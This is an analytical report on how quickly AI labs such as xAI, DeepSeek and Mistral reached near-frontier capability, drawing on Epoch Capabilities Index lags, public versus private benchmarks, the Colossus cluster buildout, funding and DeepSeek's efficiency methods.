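A small score revision cut GLM-5.1's lag by more than three months between May and June 2026, though the model itself hadn't changed. Epoch AI refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and old scores move a little each time. In a table whose analysis ran to late May, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below GPT-5's fixed 150. The first model at least as good was therefore GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, which made the lag exactly eight months. In the June table GLM-5.1 scored 150.7, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the comparison moved to Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, and the lag fell to 4.6 months.

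On the trend line, 0.7 points correspond to about 0.6 months. Muse Spark's lag grew instead, from 2.0 months in the May table to 3.9 in June and 4.6 in August, so it would have passed the three-month test only in May. When a model scores close to a record-holder, it is better to give the lag as a range or wait for more benchmarks.

Mistral had won praise for two models before Mistral Large 2. Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, scores 118.0, and Mistral Large, from February 2024, scores 121.0. Both are below GPT-4's 126.2, and their lags are 8.9 and 11.5 months. If Mistral Large counted as near-frontier, Mistral's time would be 10 months instead of 15.

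The lag compares a model with the best that anyone had released, including versions that the maker later replaced, so Mistral Large is compared with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI replaced that version in June 2023 with one that scores only 121.9. Mistral Large was less than a point behind the June version, a difference far smaller than the error in either score, so a customer comparing the two in early 2024 might well have thought them equal.

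Using the June version of GPT-4 as the fixed bar would also put DeepSeek ahead of Mistral. DeepSeek-V2, at 124.6, would clear the lower bar in May 2024, cutting DeepSeek's time from 20 months to 13. Mistral Large would still just miss it, so Mistral's time would stay at 15 months. The order of these two labs depends on which version of GPT-4 is used, which is a good reason not to rely on the GPT-4 bar for close comparisons.

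The lag is also an unreliable measure for the first half of 2023. Zhipu's small ChatGLM2-6B, from June 2023, scores 98.2, 28 points below GPT-4. The earliest model in the table with at least that score is Meta's LLaMA-13B, from 24 February 2023, so the lag is four months. Under the rule, Zhipu had therefore reached the frontier with a model that could run on one ordinary graphics card.

The results above leave out models released before mid-September 2023. Epoch AI doesn't score models from before 2023, so comparisons for those early releases would miss the much better models OpenAI already had in 2022. This stops being a problem in mid-September 2023, because GPT-4 was six months old by then and any weaker model had to be at least six months behind.

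### Public and private benchmarks

Most of the new labs release open-weight models, and there is some evidence that the ECI overstates their capabilities. If a benchmark is public, anyone can read its questions, so developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and can keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. This is harder with a private benchmark, because the organisers withhold the questions.

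*How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It recorded when a closed model first crossed each threshold and how many months later an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. It discarded cases in which an important model had not been tested, which left about 110 gaps.

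By spring 2026, the gap had reached four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. The two sets of benchmarks share no tests but show a similar pattern, so one odd benchmark is less likely to explain the result.

The threshold method measures how long a particular gap had been open when a new model closed it, which isn't quite the same as the lags in the tables above. In one of its data points, Kimi K2.5 closed a ten-month gap, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind. By the ECI, DeepSeek-R1's lag was 1.1 months, not 4.3, because its overall score beat o1-preview's and the first better model was o1, from December. The useful finding is the difference of about four months between the two kinds of benchmark, not the eight to ten months alone.

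Even that difference may overstate the real gap. People who run private tests often use Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies run the models badly. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and the makers of closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions through their own services each time someone runs the test. Both could raise closed models' scores on benchmarks that count as private. But the leading companies see far more real customer work than their rivals and have less reason to care about benchmark scores, so the gap could be wider in everyday use than on any test.

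How far behind a lab appears also depends on the combined index used. By scaling01's calculation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at coding.

All of these measures are also backward-looking and cover only released models. They show how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the newcomer's, not how long the newcomer will need to match the leaders' current one. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff in February 2026 and launched it in April through a special programme, but Epoch AI's table has no score for it. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch.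 Including Mythos Preview would not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because another released model had already passed Kimi K3's score.

If four more months is about the right correction for open models released in 2026, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 were all more than eight months behind, and neither Moonshot nor Zhipu had come near the frontier by August. The comparison of open models doesn't cover Grok and Muse Spark, which are closed, though their makers could also have trained for public tests. DeepSeek-R1 has the most room for error, since it could have been almost five months further behind than its ECI suggests and still have met the six-month limit.

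## How fast a lab can go with money and chips: xAI

xAI took 17 to 23 months to build a near-frontier model, depending on which Grok model counts as one. Mistral and DeepSeek took about as long with far less money. xAI had Elon Musk's backing and could buy almost anything for sale, so it is the best test of which steps money can shorten.

### From the founding team to Grok-2

Musk started with people who had done this work before. Fortune (2023) reported that xAI's website listed 12 men in July 2023, including Musk, and that most of them had worked at Google or its London AI lab, DeepMind. Two others came from the University of Toronto. In a staff list that November, Fortune (2023) noted that Christian Szegedy had spent nearly 13 years at Google and that Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* credited team members with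 work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team probably avoided many of the mistakes that had delayed Zhipu's researchers by months in 2022.

xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, on 3 November 2023, eight months after the company's incorporation. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the team first trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters and then improved on it, and the whole effort took four months. Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3.5's 70% and far below GPT-4's 86.4%. Because public test questions may have slipped into the training data, xAI also marked the models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that was newer than its data. Grok-1 got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%. Eight months had been enough to pass the model behind the original ChatGPT, which was by then a year old.

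Grok-2 followed in August 2024 and was probably near the frontier. xAI trained it on only about 8,000 GPUs, according to R&D World. In Business Today's colourful account of a later launch event, an engineer recalled trouble with cooling and power, and Musk put the effective number of GPUs at 6,500.

That was still enough to train a model of GPT-4's size. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the newsletter Transformer, cites leaked figures that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100, the next generation of chip, is about three times as fast. If xAI's chips were H100s, 8,000 of them could have done the same training in a little over three months, and 6,500 in about four.

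Colossus, the giant cluster xAI is best known for, came online almost three weeks after Grok-2 was announced, so it can't explain how xAI came near the frontier in 17 months. It may have helped with the improved Grok-2 released in December, and it made Grok 3 possible.

### Building Colossus in 122 days

Musk wanted 100,000 GPUs working together in one place. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders estimated that this would take 24 months, and xAI did it in 122 days. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the cluster was online, so counting back 122 days, work would have started in early May. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June, so the company may have begun work before it settled on the site, or before it told anyone.

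xAI saved the most obvious delay by not putting up a building. It took over an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee.

Power was harder to find. The factory had 15 megawatts, while R&D World estimates that the cluster drew 250 megawatts after its first expansion. xAI leased gas generators and mobile cooling units to start before the permanent equipment was ready. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's account, counts 35 gas turbines able to produce 420 megawatts, and says a 150-megawatt substation took 97 days to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional grid, approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Training also made the demand for power swing sharply, because thousands of chips work and pause in step, and xAI used Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

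Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to an Nvidia announcement carried by TechPowerUp. Nvidia supplied the chips and took part in the construction. Engineers had to track down mismatched firmware and cable faults, according to R&D World.

xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Its own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full size in February 2025, which is 62 days more than the two building phases together. There was either a pause of two months between them or some work that the headline figures leave out.

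The Decoder reported that work on a second site, Colossus 2, began on 7 March 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) found in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI had 200 megawatts ready there within six months. According to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, the Memphis grid could not supply a site as large as Musk had planned, so xAI bought a disused power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

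### The bill, the turbines and the neighbours

In *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by one of the suppliers, Kennedy describes Colossus only as a "multi-billion-dollar" cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, the first 100,000 chips would have cost about $3 billion. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, the month work on Colossus began. The company did not yet have a near-frontier model, but the round valued it at $24 billion, Fortune (2024) reported.

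Audited figures became public two years later, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's owner, filed to sell shares to the public. Its AI unit, which also contains the social network X, made $12.7 billion of capital investments in 2025 and had revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The unit's operating loss was $6.4 billion. It invested another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

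The project also burdened people in Memphis, where Fortune reported alarm at its haste and its demand for water and power. Air pollution in the area had already exceeded federal limits for three consecutive years. xAI treated its turbines as temporary equipment that needed no air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, disagreed and gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue. The next month, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, long after xAI had begun running them. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines on the Mississippi side of the state line after Tennessee residents complained, according to TBPN Digest's *xAI closes $10B raise at $200B valuation* (2025).

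Some of xAI's speed therefore came from running the turbines before getting the permit. Another lab could also use an old factory fairly easily, but it could not count on officials and courts to allow turbines to run without a permit again.

### Construction time and training time

Teslarati reported that xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025. If that is right, the 23 months from xAI's incorporation to Grok 3's release divide roughly as follows.

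| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before work on Colossus | March 2023 to early May 2024 | 14 months |
| Building Colossus | early May to early September 2024 | 4 months |
| Pretraining Grok 3 on the full cluster | September 2024 to early January 2025 | up to 4 months |
| Post-training and testing before the announcement | early January to 17 February 2025 | 6 weeks |

Training may have started on the first racks while builders were still adding others, so the second and third steps could overlap.

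Construction took about as long as pretraining, which is unusual. Outside quotes for the building work ranged from 18 to 24 months, according to R&D World. Even at 18 months, construction would have taken more than four times as long as pretraining, and Grok 3 could hardly have appeared before April 2026. xAI also could not have relied on the 8,000 GPUs it used for Grok-2, which would have needed 50 months to do as much computing as 100,000 GPUs do in four.

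But the longest wait was the 14 months before building work began, which xAI spent hiring, writing its training software, releasing Grok-1, working on Grok-2 and raising money. A lab with the cash, site and chip order ready on its first day could have started building at once. The remaining steps add up to a little under ten months, which is about the shortest time xAI's record supports for a model like Grok 3.

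Ten months is optimistic for a new company. By the time Colossus was ready, xAI's staff had trained two generations of models together and knew what tended to go wrong. A team formed when construction began would have had four months to learn the same things on rented chips before the cluster was ready. Meta's new lab also took ten months to release Muse Spark, and it had its chips from the start. Money can greatly shorten the wait for a cluster, but it does much less to shorten the training and experiments that follow.

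### Speed or efficiency

Grok 3 topped Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* called it a substantial achievement for a company less than two years old. Critics agree that xAI was fast but object to how much it spent. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". He said that better algorithms are hard to find, whereas spending money is easy.

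DeepSeek provides the best evidence for his view. It pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on about a fiftieth as many chips as the first version of Colossus had. It then used that model to make DeepSeek-R1, which came out four weeks before Grok 3 and scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a more mixed case. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that xAI claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But in Epoch AI's June 2026 table, Grok 4 has the same score as OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month, and OpenAI had used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for its previous large model.

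Musk answered that speed was the aim. Teslarati reported that at a recruiting event he cited the SR-71, a spy plane whose only defence was to accelerate and which no enemy ever shot down. The argument has some merit. At the frontier's recent pace, a lab whose cluster arrives 14 to 20 months later has to build a model 16 to 23 ECI points better to be as close to the frontier. In the spring of 2024, xAI could also buy Nvidia's chips but not DeepSeek's methods.

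Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* cites a draft in which the first parts of Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual figure, and calculates that the rent would repay the investment in under a month. The $2.7 million figure can hardly include the chips. SpaceX's AI unit spent $20.4 billion on capital investments between January 2025 and March 2026, which Anthropic's payments would take about 16 months to cover, ignoring running costs.

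The rental income makes Colossus a better investment than the critics expected, without making xAI more efficient at developing models. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* interprets the deal as partly an admission that Grok had underperformed, since a lab whose own models needed the whole cluster would have little to rent out. xAI agreed to rent out all of Colossus 1 even though it didn't have an unusually large supply of chips by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had computing power equal to 600,000 to 700,000 H100s, less than half of OpenAI's 1.7 million.

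### SpaceX, the departures and the latest Grok models

Musk merged xAI with X in 2025 and folded the combined company into SpaceX in February 2026, which gave the lab access to a much larger company's cash. The AI unit lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone had once taken in per quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

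Members of the founding team were already leaving by then. Kyle Kosic had returned to OpenAI in 2024. Szegedy and Babuschkin left in 2025, and by February 2026 at least six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

xAI's models had also fallen behind. Grok 4.3, from April 2026, scored 148.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a little below GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old. xAI was therefore no longer near the frontier under the six-month rule.

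xAI recovered over the summer. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, 23 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62) and just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The index emphasizes coding and agent tasks, which may make both Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 look closer to the leaders than they are.

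SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with a new base model and longer, harder reinforcement learning. In the company's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

Musk said in November that the next version, Grok 4.8, could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He expected Grok 5 to beat it, perhaps in two or three months. His engineers had meanwhile spent six to eight months rewriting the lab's training software from scratch. Grok 5 had been due in the first quarter of 2026 but was still not out on 7 December, even though SpaceX had enough chips to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 GPUs.

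## What a lab already owned before it was founded: DeepSeek

DeepSeek came near the frontier about as quickly as xAI, but it began with resources that xAI had to buy. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been building AI clusters since 2019.

A lab's head start is the chips, staff, software and money it already has when it is officially founded. Its speed after founding is how quickly it builds a near-frontier model from that point. A lab with a big enough head start can look fast even if its team works at an ordinary pace.

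### High-Flyer's clusters

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded it in 2015, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. The Chinese journalist 于 reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on its first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, which had 1,100 GPUs. Fire-Flyer 2, which followed in 2021, cost about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

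Liang told 于 that investing alone would have needed only a few GPUs, and that he built the clusters mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing. One business partner, who didn't take the plan seriously, told the Financial Times that Liang was "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips and could not explain his vision (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

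The United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in October 2022. By May 2023, according to a count Yu cited, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer's early purchase saved DeepSeek time and also gave it a cluster that a Chinese start-up founded in 2023 could not legally have bought.

The cluster was also cheap for its size. Many popular models in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters, so High-Flyer chose a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares the cluster with Nvidia's standard design. Each of High-Flyer's chips did about 83% as much work and the whole cluster cost half as much, so it provided about 65% more computing for the money.

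The drawback was a slower network. Eight GPUs shared one network card, whereas Nvidia's servers had nine cards for eight GPUs. Chips on a slow network spend time waiting for data from each other. High-Flyer's engineers tried to make up for this in software. Their HFReduce program adds up results from many chips while the chips keep calculating, and HaiScale divides a large model among chips. The HAI Platform schedules jobs and handles hardware faults. The engineers had run a cluster far larger than Zhipu's for over a year before DeepSeek existed, so they had already seen the kinds of faults that delayed Zhipu.

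DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a later chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules, so the A100s don't directly explain that model. The old cluster had enough computing power to train V3 in about five weeks if every chip had run at half the speed An and colleagues measured. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose experts sit on different chips and exchange data constantly, and the old network was poorly suited to that. An and colleagues proposed a new design with more network cards for such models. The A100s were more useful for experiments and early language models.

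Nobody outside the company knows how many newer chips DeepSeek could use. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 chips from the H800's generation.

### Inexperienced staff and no outside investors

High-Flyer announced its large-model project on 11 April 2023 and named it DeepSeek in May. The first team was already in place by then, with some members on loan from the fund. Liang said hiring had begun at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular.

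Liang hired for ability and gave most of the core technical jobs to people who had graduated within the past two years. He argued that an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while a beginner has to keep trying and may find a solution that suits the situation better. In July 2024 he told 于 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had returned from abroad. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned summary of a press article, reports that of 172 researchers who worked on DeepSeek's models up to R1, over 70% were under 30 and over 70% had no doctorate. It also says most staff go home between six and seven in the evening, because Liang thinks tired people make decisions that waste GPU time.

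xAI hired veterans of Google and OpenAI instead, and took about as long. That doesn't make experience worthless, because DeepSeek's beginners had unusual resources. Anyone with an idea could use chips from the training cluster without approval, and Liang set no limit on how many. A start-up that rents its chips by the hour could hardly allow this, so the hiring policy depended partly on the hardware.

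The lab's independence from investors was only partly Liang's choice. He approached venture capitalists in 2023, but they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes, while he wanted to do research. According to labindex, he offered them a capped return and no institution accepted. High-Flyer funded the lab instead. With nobody pressing it for revenue, DeepSeek could spend months on a new model design, and it didn't release a phone app until January 2025. In 2024 Liang said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the ban on advanced chips as the problem, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

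### The models from late 2023 to 2026

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | November 2023 | up to 33 billion | all | first release, specialised in programming |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 67 billion | all | first large general-purpose model |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | latent attention, and fine-grained experts in a large model |
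| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8-bit training and a better way of balancing the experts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | long reasoning, learned by reinforcement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | compressed attention for very long texts |

LLM 67B was a fairly conventional model, close in design to Meta's Llama. Liang thought copying Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted to sell applications, but that Llama's design was two generations behind the best. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing as the leaders to get the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount needed and poorer use of data doubled it again.

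V2 made DeepSeek known for low prices. It cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, about one-seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba and others followed. Liang said he had set the price slightly above cost and had not meant to start a price war.

DeepSeek's work on R1 overlapped with its work on V3, so the gap of less than four weeks between their releases understates how long R1 took. DeepSeek (2026) dates a preview called R1-Lite to 20 November 2024, five weeks before V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's post-training drew on an R1-series model.

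### Four ways to save computing

**Multi-head latent attention** reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. When a language model produces a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones to decide which matter. For this it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key (used to judge relevance) and a value (the information to pass on). The model has many attention heads, which make separate comparisons, so in each layer it normally stores

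2 × heads × numbers per head

for every token. DeepSeek's method stores one short compressed list instead and rebuilds the keys and values from it, plus a small extra key that records the token's position. 于 put the memory needed at 5 to 13% of the usual amount.

Latent attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. That also helps training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers.

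**Fine-grained experts** reduce the computing needed for training. A model with 16 experts that sends each token to two of them has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and sending each token to eight of the 64 pieces keeps the arithmetic per token the same but allows over 4.4 billion combinations, so each piece can specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also keeps at least one shared expert that handles every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same basics.

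A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if its router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek added a small positive or negative adjustment to each expert's score, used only when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

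**Low-precision training** stores numbers with fewer digits. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and the H800 can process it up to twice as fast. But it can have only 256 different values, and rounding errors can build up over a long run, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for part of the work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

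**Reinforcement learning on checkable problems** lets a program do the marking, for instance by running the model's code on test cases, so nobody has to judge each attempt. DeepSeek's algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer each question several times and grades the attempts against one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods train a second large network to predict how well the model will do, but DeepSeek avoids this by using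 the group average instead.

DeepSeek developed these methods after it was founded, rather than inheriting them finished from High-Flyer. According to Liang, latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team needed months to make it work. The methods therefore help explain DeepSeek's speed after founding, although the spare chips that made such experiments easy were part of its head start.

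### How fast was DeepSeek?

The next table measures the time to DeepSeek-V3, the lab's first near-frontier model, from five possible starting points.

| DeepSeek's clock starts with | Date | Months to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's first large cluster | 2019 | 60 to 72 |
| The cluster of 10,000 A100s | 2021 | 36 to 48 |
| First hiring for language models | end of 2022 | about 24 |
| High-Flyer's announcement | April 2023 | 20 |
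| Company registration | c. July 2023 | 17 |

Counting from the first cluster makes DeepSeek slower than Anthropic, but it overstates the time DeepSeek spent on language models. High-Flyer spent much of that period on finance and general AI research, and began hiring for language models only in late 2022, after ChatGPT appeared. That date is a better starting point, since hiring is a first step towards serious work, and using it adds about four months to the usual figure.

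The 20 months are a fair measure of how long the project took, but not of how long a newcomer would need to repeat it. A newcomer would first have to find the money, chips and engineers. Mistral did this within its 15 months by raising money and renting chips, so a lab in Europe did not need a rich parent company. In China, though, cloud companies were short of high-end GPUs in 2023. Moonshot started at about the same time as DeepSeek, without a hedge fund behind it, and took more than a year longer. Chips were only one of the differences between them, but the comparison suggests that High-Flyer's stock of chips helped DeepSeek considerably.

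The choice of start date doesn't affect how fast DeepSeek progressed after its first models. R1 came out eight and a half months after V2 and was about as many points behind the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index as V2 had been. DeepSeek therefore kept up with the leaders while they were improving very quickly, with a small team and restricted chips. OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have been another kind of shortcut.

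### Why V4 took 15 months after R1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1 and 16 months after V3. V3 had come out less than eight months after V2. V4 came in two sizes, and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have pretrained both in about 200 days at V3's pace, so the final training runs can't account for the wait. DeepSeek kept improving its older models in the meantime, ending with V3.2 in December 2025.

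DeepSeek seems to have lost the most time trying to change chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1. The lab tried to train a successor, R2, on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek has not released a model called R2.

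ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources described a serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025. One insider said the lab was adapting to new chips at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training.

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek finally used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors, while ChinaTalk says the model still relied on Nvidia's. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), fits ChinaTalk's account better, because much of the software it describes uses features of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's chips can run the finished model, which may explain the confusion.

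V4 was also harder to build than V3. It can handle a million tokens at once, and ordinary attention requires a great deal of computation at that length. V4-Pro uses two kinds of compressed attention in alternating layers. One merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one, then uses only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. The other merges the entries for every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries, of which there are fewer than 8,000 for a million tokens. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values.

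DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy while training V3. During V4's training, the error repeatedly jumped, and going back to a saved copy helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. They capped these values and, when a jump occurred, temporarily used a slightly older version of the network to choose the experts. They admitted that they did not fully understand why these remedies worked.

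Staff and money became problems too. According to labindex, most people stayed, but those who left included core authors of the first DeepSeek LLM and of R1. Less than two years after Liang said money had never been the problem, DeepSeek put off training an image-generation model because it was short of computing power and cash, according to ChinaTalk.

The sources don't show exactly how much each cause contributed to the delay, but they do show that the fund's early purchases were no longer enough. At V4's release, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many customers V4-Pro could serve. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

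DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months in reasoning, but ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported that the official version of V4-Pro followed on 13 August, with what the company said were much better agent abilities. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, an update of the smaller model, in September and revised it in October.

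By then the lab had given up its financial independence. Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that DeepSeek's first outside round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at over $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, twice as much as Tencent, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). In October DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan more and had hired a bank to prepare a share listing in Shanghai.

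## Coming near the frontier and staying there: Mistral

A lab that comes near the frontier doesn't necessarily stay there. DeepSeek was about a month behind the frontier when it released R1 in January 2025. By Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, it was 8.5 months behind when it previewed V4-Pro in April 2026. The clearest case is Mistral, which came near the frontier in about 15 months, probably faster than any other lab founded in 2023. None of its later models with a score has come within six months of the frontier.

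### How a lab falls behind

A lab's lag grows by a month every month until the lab releases a better model. If that model doesn't make up for all the time since the last release, the lab ends up further behind than it was at that release.

Mistral lost ground in this way between July 2024 and May 2025:

1. Mistral Large 2 came out on 24 July 2024. The first model at least as good was GPT-4 Turbo, from 9 April, so the lag was 3.5 months.
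2. Mistral Medium 3 came out on 7 May 2025, 9.4 months later. The first model at least as good was OpenAI's o1-mini, from 12 September 2024, which was 5.1 months newer than GPT-4 Turbo.
3. Mistral had therefore covered 5.1 months of the frontier's progress in 9.4 months. Its lag at release grew by the difference, 4.3 months, to 7.8.

Mistral's models gained almost eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that time, or about 10 a year, but the frontier was rising by about 15 a year.

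A model's rank falls even faster. The updated Mistral Large 2 of November 2024 ranked 11th of 93 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*. By mid-2026 it ranked 171st of 260, so about 160 of the 167 models added since its release scored higher.

### From Mistral 7B to Mistral Large 4

Arthur Mensch came to Mistral from Google's DeepMind, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the first Llama model. They closed a €105 million seed round within weeks of founding the company.

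The company's first models were small and unusually good for their size. Mistral 7B scored 111.5 on the ECI, compared with 105.2 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Mixtral 8x7B scored 117.8, above the largest Llama 2 and level with the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Both Mistral models scored far below GPT-4. Mistral then turned to larger models, and did not release the weights of Mistral Large.

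After the November 2024 update, Mistral went about a year without a new Large model. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks the company's documentation, lists three versions of Mistral Small and two of Mistral Medium in that time. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, followed by Small 4 and Medium 3.5 in spring 2026.

The next table lists Mistral's main models alongside the company's money and chips. The scores come from Epoch AI's June 2026 table. A "c." marks a sum that press reports usually give, and a dash marks a missing figure.

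| Release | Model | ECI | Lag at release, in months | Latest funding round | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 111.5 | at least 6.5 | €105 million, June 2023 | rented |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 117.8 | 8.9 | c. €385 million, December 2023 | – |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 120.9 | 11.5 | c. €385 million, December 2023 | – |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 127.5 | 3.5 | c. €600 million, June 2024 | – |
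| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | 7.8 | c. €600 million, June 2024 | – |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | – | – | c. €1.7 billion, September 2025 | 3,000 Nvidia H200s |
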